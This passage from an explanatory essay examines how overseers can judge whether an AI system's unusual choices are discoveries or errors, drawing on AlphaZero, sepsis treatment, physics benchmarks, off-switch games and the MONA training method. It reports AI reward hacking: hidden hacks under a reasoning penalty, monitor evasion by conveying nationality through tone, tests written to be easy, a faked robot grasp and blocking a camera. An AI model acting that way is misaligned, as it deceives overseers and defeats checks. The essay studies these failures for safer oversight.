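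Another trial, registered as NCT07025096, may show whether doctors judge a treatment differently when they don't know where it came from. According to the registry copy published by Syfrah (2025), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania planned to recruit 350 clinicians. Each would review eight written cases of sepsis with severe lung injury, four with an AI system's treatment recommendations and four with the treatment that real clinicians gave. The clinicians would rate the safety and appropriateness of each treatment and guess its source. The researchers expected to finish in May 2026, but the registry copy, last updated in February, contains no results.

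The trial's main outcome is how often clinicians correctly guess whether a recommendation came from a colleague or a machine. If they can't tell, that will be reassuring about the system's ordinary competence, but it won't be evidence of discovery. A system that had found a better treatment would probably be easy to identify, because no clinician would have recommended that treatment. The ratings of safety and appropriateness may be more informative, since clinicians will rate each recommendation without knowing its source.

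### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a more demanding test because experts can study a machine's idea and then try to use it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

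They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the other, so these positions were likely to involve ideas that the network had learned late in training. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play from each position and several inferior ones. The researchers looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that separated them, by solving

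$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{at every step }t$$

Here $z_t^+$ is a list of numbers describing the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ describes its activity at the same step of an inferior line. The concept is the list of weights $v$. It must score the preferred line at least as high as the inferior one at every step, and minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, keeps most of them at zero. For concepts that involve preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

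Many of these candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They used a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the later version's moves. They trained it on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. They also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to tell whether the first had learned the concept or just improved in general. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

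The researchers then tested the remaining concepts for novelty. They compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if activity patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. The test relies on how AlphaZero's network represents human games, so a concept could pass even if grandmasters already understood it in other terms.

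The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages without matching them to players. The percentages correspond to these counts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
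|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, they improved from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 52 (46%). If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. But the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practiced on ordinary puzzles. Some of the improvement could have come from easier puzzles in the last round or from the players getting used to the format.

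The players' comments add some evidence that they understood the ideas. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, the weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen and still stand better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained what provoking the pawn advance achieved. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

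### Why successful teaching counts for more than failure

If a student can use a concept in new positions, the concept must capture something that those positions have in common. If AlphaZero had overrated a move because of a random error in one position, studying that move would not help anyone choose well in others. Successful teaching therefore makes it less likely that a strange choice was a random error.

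Successful teaching does not rule out a systematic error, because bad habits can be taught too. The CoastRunners agent could have taught other agents to circle in the lagoon. The chess study always counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so a grandmaster who learned one of its bad habits would also have scored better. The main evidence that AlphaZero's ideas are good is that it wins with them. Grandmasters could also examine the lines of play that justified each move.

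Failure to teach an idea is weaker evidence than success, because teaching can fail for many reasons. Suppose a teaching method works for 30% of real insights but appears to work for 5% of false ones. Success multiplies the odds that an idea is real by 0.30/0.05, or 6, which raises a probability of 50% to 86%. Failure multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, which lowers the same probability only to 42%.

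Several features of the chess study made players likely to fail to learn even good ideas. The players saw only four examples of each concept, and the method could find only concepts that fit a simple linear pattern in the network. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose another, which counted as a wrong answer. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, but rejected a similar idea in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be hard to learn or need more examples.

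Grandmasters may also have good reasons not to copy a move they understand. AlphaZero assumes a strong opponent, can calculate long variations, and gains nothing by winning sooner. A player who is tired or short of time may do better with a safer move, even if it is slightly worse against perfect play. By contrast, KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could give a real explanation of why Move 37 works. An overseer who accepted only ideas that experts could learn would have rejected it.

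### When the answer key is wrong

In theoretical physics, a disagreement with an AI system has led experts to correct their own work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and each has a definite answer that is hard to guess. With web access and code execution, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3.

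The researchers at first thought Astra had made several more mistakes. When they examined those answers and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every case, the specialist's corrected answer agreed with Astra's.

This is strong evidence that Astra was right, because two long calculations are unlikely to reach the same hard-to-guess answer by chance. The specialists may have known Astra's answer, but that knowledge is less likely to sway an expert redoing a calculation than a doctor judging whether a dose seems reasonable. Doctors can't recalculate the right dose for a patient with sepsis, so this kind of review would not settle a disagreement about sepsis treatment.

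Checking only the disagreements would miss any error that the specialist and the model shared, because their answers would match. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared errors more plausible.

It also matters which system disagrees. Even against the corrected key, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed 23 of the 50 problems. On a problem about four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas that are valid only in five dimensions, an error that would have been obvious to an expert. These models were usually wrong when they disagreed with the key, whereas Astra's disagreements were usually due to errors in the key. But without web access, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly declared two of those impossible to solve.

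### When training rewards approval

Expert review becomes less reliable if training rewards a system for passing it. People judged the robot hand's grasp from video, and their approval was the proxy reward. The system learned to place the hand in front of the object without grasping it, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The judges may have been honest and careful, and better ones might not have helped, since the video lacked the information they needed until the researchers added depth cues.

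The reward for explanations could also be misspecified. If developers trained a sepsis system to write explanations that doctors accept, training would reward whatever persuades doctors, including a convincing argument for a bad dose. The experiment in which a poor explanation was as influential as a good one suggests this risk is real.

Google has reported a similar effect on written reasoning, the intermediate text that a language model produces before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became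 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

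On these figures, silence about hacking also became weaker evidence that a solution was honest. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 solutions were hacks at the start of training and that honest solutions never mention hacking. About 22 hacks would go unmentioned, so a solution that didn't mention hacking would have about a 3% chance of being a hack. By the end of training, there would be 252 hacks, about 92 of them unmentioned, and that chance would be 11%.

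A model's admission that it took a shortcut is therefore strong evidence that it did, but the lack of an admission is weaker evidence that it didn't, especially after training that penalized admissions. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Even at the start, the model failed to mention about one hack in nine, so reasoning can be incomplete without any penalty. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because there was no benchmark for it yet. Methods that detect hacking from behavior can help because they don't depend on what a model admits.

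A stated reason can still be useful if it makes a claim that people can check without trusting the model. Grandmasters could play through AlphaZero's preferred lines, and physicists could redo a calculation. A sepsis system might justify a higher vasopressor dose by predicting that the patient's urine output will recover within four hours. If urine output doesn't recover, the doctor has a good reason to reconsider the dose, though the patient may not live longer even if it does.

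## When should an overseer let the machine's choice stand?

An overseer usually has to decide before anyone knows whether a strange choice is a discovery or a mistake. Suppose that an unusual act is worth +10 if it is a discovery and −20 if it is not, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The evidence so far gives a 60% probability of a discovery. Letting the machine act is then worth, on average,

$$0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2$$

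so doing nothing would be better. An overseer who can veto individual acts may do better still, depending on how well the vetoes separate good acts from bad ones.

| Overseer | Average value |
|---|---|
| None: the machine always acts | −2 |
| Never makes a mistake | 6 |
| Errs 20% of the time, in both directions | 3.2 |
| Stops every bad act and 80% of good ones | 1.2 |

The cautious overseer in the last row scores 4.8 points lower than a perfect one and 2 points lower than one who errs 20% of the time. This loss is easy to overlook because there is no record of the good acts that never happened. Still, the cautious overseer's score of 1.2 is higher than the score from banning the machine or leaving it alone. If a bad act lost more than 45 points instead of 20, the cautious overseer would also outperform the one who errs 20% of the time.

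Real reviewers fall in between. The intensive-care doctors in the simulated ward stopped 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice. At those rates, they would score 2.9 here.

The right decision also depends on the probability of a discovery, which the tests in earlier sections can change. With an overseer who errs 20% of the time, it is best to refuse all such acts if the probability is below 33%, review each one if it is between 33% and 89%, and let the machine act if it is higher. Above 89%, the overseer's mistaken vetoes lose more than the correct ones save. For the cautious overseer, this threshold is 71%. In the earlier example of repeated tests, the probability that a departure from expert practice was a discovery reached 90% after four independent passes. When the tests shared a flaw, the probability never rose above 26%.

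### Why a machine might wait for permission

The table assumes that the machine accepts a veto. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine that maximizes value would have a reason to. In their game, a robot is considering an act worth $U$ to a person, but it is uncertain about $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the act and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an act worth $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

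$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

In the example above, $\Delta$ is 6 with a perfect overseer and 3.2 with one who errs 20% of the time.

If the person always allows good acts and stops bad ones, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting, however confident the robot is. At a 99% probability of a discovery, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, because the person would stop the act in the 1% of cases where it would do harm.

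Human error weakens this incentive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they show that

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the person's approval rises with the value of the act, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's approval tracks the value of the act. The second is the loss the overrides would cause if they were unrelated to that value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a person of limited rationality: the robot will leave its off switch alone only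 if it is uncertain what the person wants.

This argument can mislead an overseer if the robot's uncertainty is wrong. If the robot assigns a 95% probability to a discovery when the evidence supports only 60%, it calculates an expected value of 8.5 for acting and 7.4 for waiting for an overseer who errs 20% of the time, so it acts. At 60%, the expected values are −2 for acting and 3.2 for waiting. The optimizer's curse makes this kind of overconfidence likely, so an overseer should not let the robot's own estimate determine whether its choice needs review. Making the robot doubt everything would not solve the problem, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive uncertainty reduced the value the robot produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

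The argument for waiting also depends on the person in the game having some idea of what the act is worth. Professionals in 2016 would probably have vetoed move 37, and they would have vetoed most bad moves on the fifth line too. When approval is unrelated to value, the first term of the formula is close to zero. The argument is therefore weakest for the most original choices, because experts' vetoes are least informative about them.

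### When departing from orders helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. A robot that obeys every order can do no better than the person giving them, but one that works out the person's aims can do better if the person makes mistakes. For example, if someone who wants quick journeys orders the faster route nine times out of ten, the robot could learn the aim from all ten orders and correct the mistaken one.

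Milli and colleagues prove that an ideal robot of this kind never does worse, on average, than an obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but their orders are noisier, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

The proof requires the robot's model of human aims to include the true one. If $\theta$ is a possible set of aims, the robot updates its probability by

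$$P(\theta\mid\text{orders})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(\text{orders}\mid\theta)$$

If the designers left the true aims out of the model, $P(\theta)$ is zero, and no number of orders can raise it. Suppose a tokamak controller's model assumes that the physicists care only about keeping the plasma steady and its shape accurate. They order it to stop using certain coils, though avoiding those coils makes both slightly worse. No positive weights on steadiness and shape could justify that order, so the controller would treat it as a mistake and keep using the coils. A controller whose model included mechanical strain could learn from the same order that the physicists care about strain.

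In simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still learned to improve on the orders. Designers should therefore include too many possibly relevant features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether any aims in its model could explain each one. If many orders remain unexplained, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this improved results when the model lacked features and did no lasting harm when it didn't. But a trial period can't reveal a concern that doesn't come up during it, such as a rare disaster. Unexplained orders could also come from habit or fear of blame, in which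 case the robot would defer to the experts for a bad reason.

### Peers, second opinions and vetoes

Hospitals usually use the machine to advise a doctor, who makes the decision, so philosophers have asked how much a disagreement should change the doctor's mind. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, treat it as a possible dispute between peers, who are equally competent at the task. Their example, which Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, is a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently with similar confidence. Grote and Berens thought it could be reasonable for the doctor to defer, since the algorithm had probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they worried that doctors cannot judge how reliable a diagnosis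 is when they cannot see how the algorithm reached it.

Another way to treat the two as peers is to average their probabilities, an approach described in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*. If the doctor gives a treatment a 20% chance of being best and the machine gives it 90%, the average is 55%. Averaging is sensible if both have the same evidence and are equally reliable in such cases, but it is a poor rule when one has information the other lacks. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that hospitals cannot electronically record every loss of fluid, so the AI Clinician might recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see is already waterlogged. The doctor should then give the machine's 90% very little weight.

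Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that an AI system is a peer, because it cannot exchange reasons with the doctor as a colleague would. They propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor needs to ask another physician only if the system disagrees with the doctor's diagnosis. They warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) that a doctor could avoid the second opinion by looking at the machine's answer first and working backwards to the same diagnosis. One remedy is a system that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

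Pozzi and colleagues object that some patients cannot wait for another doctor, and that this doctor might propose a third treatment. Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, since the doctor and the machine can both be wrong. They are especially likely to both be wrong when the machine has learned from doctors' records.

The rule may also let few additional discoveries through, because the second physician probably had the same training as the first. Suppose each reviewer stops every bad act and 80% of good ones, and an act goes ahead if either reviewer approves it. If their judgments are independent, 36% of good acts go ahead, and the value in the opening example rises from 1.2 to about 2.2. If they always agree, the value stays at 1.2.

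Laws and guidelines mostly give the human a veto instead. Pozzi and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output. They object that such rules rarely specify when to use the veto, and that vetoes can do harm. In 2015, someone at the English theme park Alton Towers overruled a computerized safety system on a rollercoaster, and the resulting crash seriously injured five people.

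Habli and colleagues raise a more basic problem. If doctors work out their own answer every time, the machine adds little, but if they accept its advice without doing so, their veto does not protect patients. The dilemma is real but probably less stark than this, because a doctor can check a recommendation for specific faults, such as a blood test that looks like a laboratory error, without working out the whole answer. Such checks work less well for advice like the AI Clinician's, which may have no visible fault.

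Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure. In their example, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers close monitoring. The disagreement might lead the doctor to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners instead. Looking for the source of a disagreement is sensible, but a compromise needs its own evidence, because it can be worse than either alternative. Hospitals also need some rule for cases in which the doctor has no time to investigate.

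*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* offers a more practical version, in which disagreement prompts the doctor to check the system's inputs and evidence, what it left out, and which objective it optimizes. Asking the machine to reconsider does not replace these checks. The paper cites a test of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?" changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

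### Limiting departures in advance

Designers can reduce the number of hard cases by restricting what the machine may propose. One method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, falls back on expert practice when there are few records. The designer sets a minimum number of records for each treatment. Any treatment below the minimum goes to the same share of patients as it does under doctors, and all the remaining patients get the best of the treatments that meet the minimum.

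Suppose the records contain 260 decisions about similar patients:

| Treatment | Times doctors chose it | Survival | Share under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 156 (60%) | 80% | 0% |
| B | 91 (35%) | 84% | 95% |
| C | 13 (5%) | 92% | 5% |

An ordinary optimizer would give everyone C. But even if C's true survival rate were only 80%, there would be a 23% chance of at least 12 of 13 patients surviving. With a minimum of 50 records, the new policy still gives C to 5% of patients and moves the others to B. This also keeps the policy closer to expert practice, where the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved for imperfect rewards is strongest.

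The method protects against errors from small samples but not against confounding, however many records there are. It can at best identify C as a candidate for a trial, not establish that C is a discovery.

Another approach is to offer a set of near-optimal options and let the clinician choose. The machine might include every action $a$ whose estimated value satisfies

$$Q(s,a)\;\ge\;(1-\zeta)\,\max_{a'}Q(s,a')$$

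where $\zeta$ is the largest acceptable loss as a fraction of the best value. If five doses have estimated survival rates of 81%, 80%, 79%, 74% and 60%, and $\zeta$ is 0.03, the doctor may choose any of the first three. The choice can then reflect things the machine did not know, such as how the patient looks or what the patient wants. A set is also a more honest output than a single dose, given that sepsis algorithms trained from different random starts recommended different doses with similar estimated values.

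Small losses can add up over a long treatment. With 18 decisions and a 3% loss at each, the guaranteed value is only $0.97^{18}$, or 58%, of the best. Designers can prevent this by assuming, when they calculate each option's value, that later choices will be the worst the sets allow. This makes the sets smaller. But a set cannot correct a bad score. If the machine greatly overestimates the value of one dangerous dose, the set will include that dose and may exclude the good ones.

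### Rewarding only plans that an overseer approves

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a restriction on training itself. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for all the rewards that follow it, so training can produce long plans that nobody understands. MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$:

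$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

The approval score is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their being correct, but not on their covering the whole problem. For a function that identifies prime numbers, ten tests that use only primes would be correct, and code that always answers "yes" would pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests like these, but MONA did not, because it didn't reward the test-writing step for making the later code easier to write. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the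 training reward but higher on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve it from the rewritten text. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor did not detect this. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced this model's performance. It did not affect a model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

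The third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent in a simple grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the game. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

These results depend heavily on where the approval comes from. In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a policy that already behaved as they wanted. An overseer judging a real discovery would not have such a policy. Moderately noisy approval still worked if the agent could optimize a few steps ahead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the main result and then tried approval models learned from data. According to its abstract, the best of these produced no reward hacking, but the agent did what its designers intended only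 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

The overseer must also base approval on a prediction, not on observed results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the loan model finish each case and used the resulting score as the approval, the hidden signals about nationality returned. Asking better forecasters could widen the range of acceptable plans but carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high score, and lead the overseer to approve the plan.

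MONA does not prevent single-step exploits, such as writing code that just lists the expected answers to the tests. It also prevents some discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because people did not foresee its value. Giving up such discoveries would bring no benefit in Go, where the reward is exactly right. It may be worthwhile where the reward is unreliable and its failures are hard to detect, for the same reason that the cautious overseer can be. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could usually still find and fix those systems' exploits. The loss of discoveries need not be permanent, because an overseer who learns why a strange plan works can approve similar plans later.

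### Introducing a policy in stages

An overseer can choose an option between a ban and full control. The safest start is silent running, in which nobody acts on the machine's recommendations. The Imperial team's planned shadow-mode study of the AI Clinician, in about 15 patients, is an example. Silent running can reveal broken inputs, impossible doses and how often the machine disagrees with experts. But 15 patients are too few to rule out occasional dangerous advice. If the machine gave no dangerous advice for any of the 15, the true rate could still be as high as 18% of patients, at 95% confidence. Silent running of any length also cannot show whether patients would have done better on the machine's advice.

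The next option is a small trial that people can reverse. Suppose the act in the opening example can first be tried at a tenth of its size, with a tenth of the gain or loss, and that this reveals whether it is a discovery. The trial loses 0.2 points on average. The overseer then uses the act at full size only if the trial worked, which is worth 6 points the first time. The net gain is 5.8 points, almost as much as with a perfect overseer.

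An overseer also needs less evidence to let the machine act when the act can be reversed. If people could undo a bad act quickly enough to limit the loss to 2 points instead of 20, an overseer who errs 20% of the time should let the machine act once the probability of a discovery passes 44%, not 89%. But a short trial can miss slow harms, such as metal fatigue in a tokamak's coils, as well as gains that take a long time to appear. The overseer should ask in advance when the claimed benefit ought to appear and what signs to expect before then.

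If the outcome is noisy, as survival is in sepsis, only a randomized comparison is likely to settle the matter. It should focus on patients for whom the machine's choice differs from the doctors', because the others receive the same treatment either way. An earlier section estimated that detecting a 10% relative reduction in deaths would take about 12,000 patients. If the choices differed for only a quarter of patients, and the machine's choice reduced deaths by 10% among them, a trial of everyone would dilute the effect to a quarter of its size and need about 192,000 patients. Screening 48,000 patients and randomizing only the 12,000 for whom the choices differed would provide the same evidence.

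The overseer should fix the stopping rules before the trial starts. Someone who checks the results five times, and stops as soon as a standard test reaches the 5% level, will find a difference about 14% of the time when none exists. Requiring roughly the 1.6% level at each of the five checks brings the overall rate back to 5%. Stopping for harm can require less evidence, since wrongly ending a trial usually does less harm than continuing a dangerous one. The rules should also state what result would lead the overseer to adopt the policy. Otherwise, experts who dislike it can keep asking for one more study, and its developers can blame any bad result on how people used it.

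Approval after a trial applies to the version tested, under the trial's conditions. Habli and colleagues argue that safety checks have to continue after a hospital adopts a system, because doctors adapt their work to it and treatments change. When developers retrain the policy or alter its reward, the overseer should return the policy to silent running, because its new disagreements with experts have no track record.
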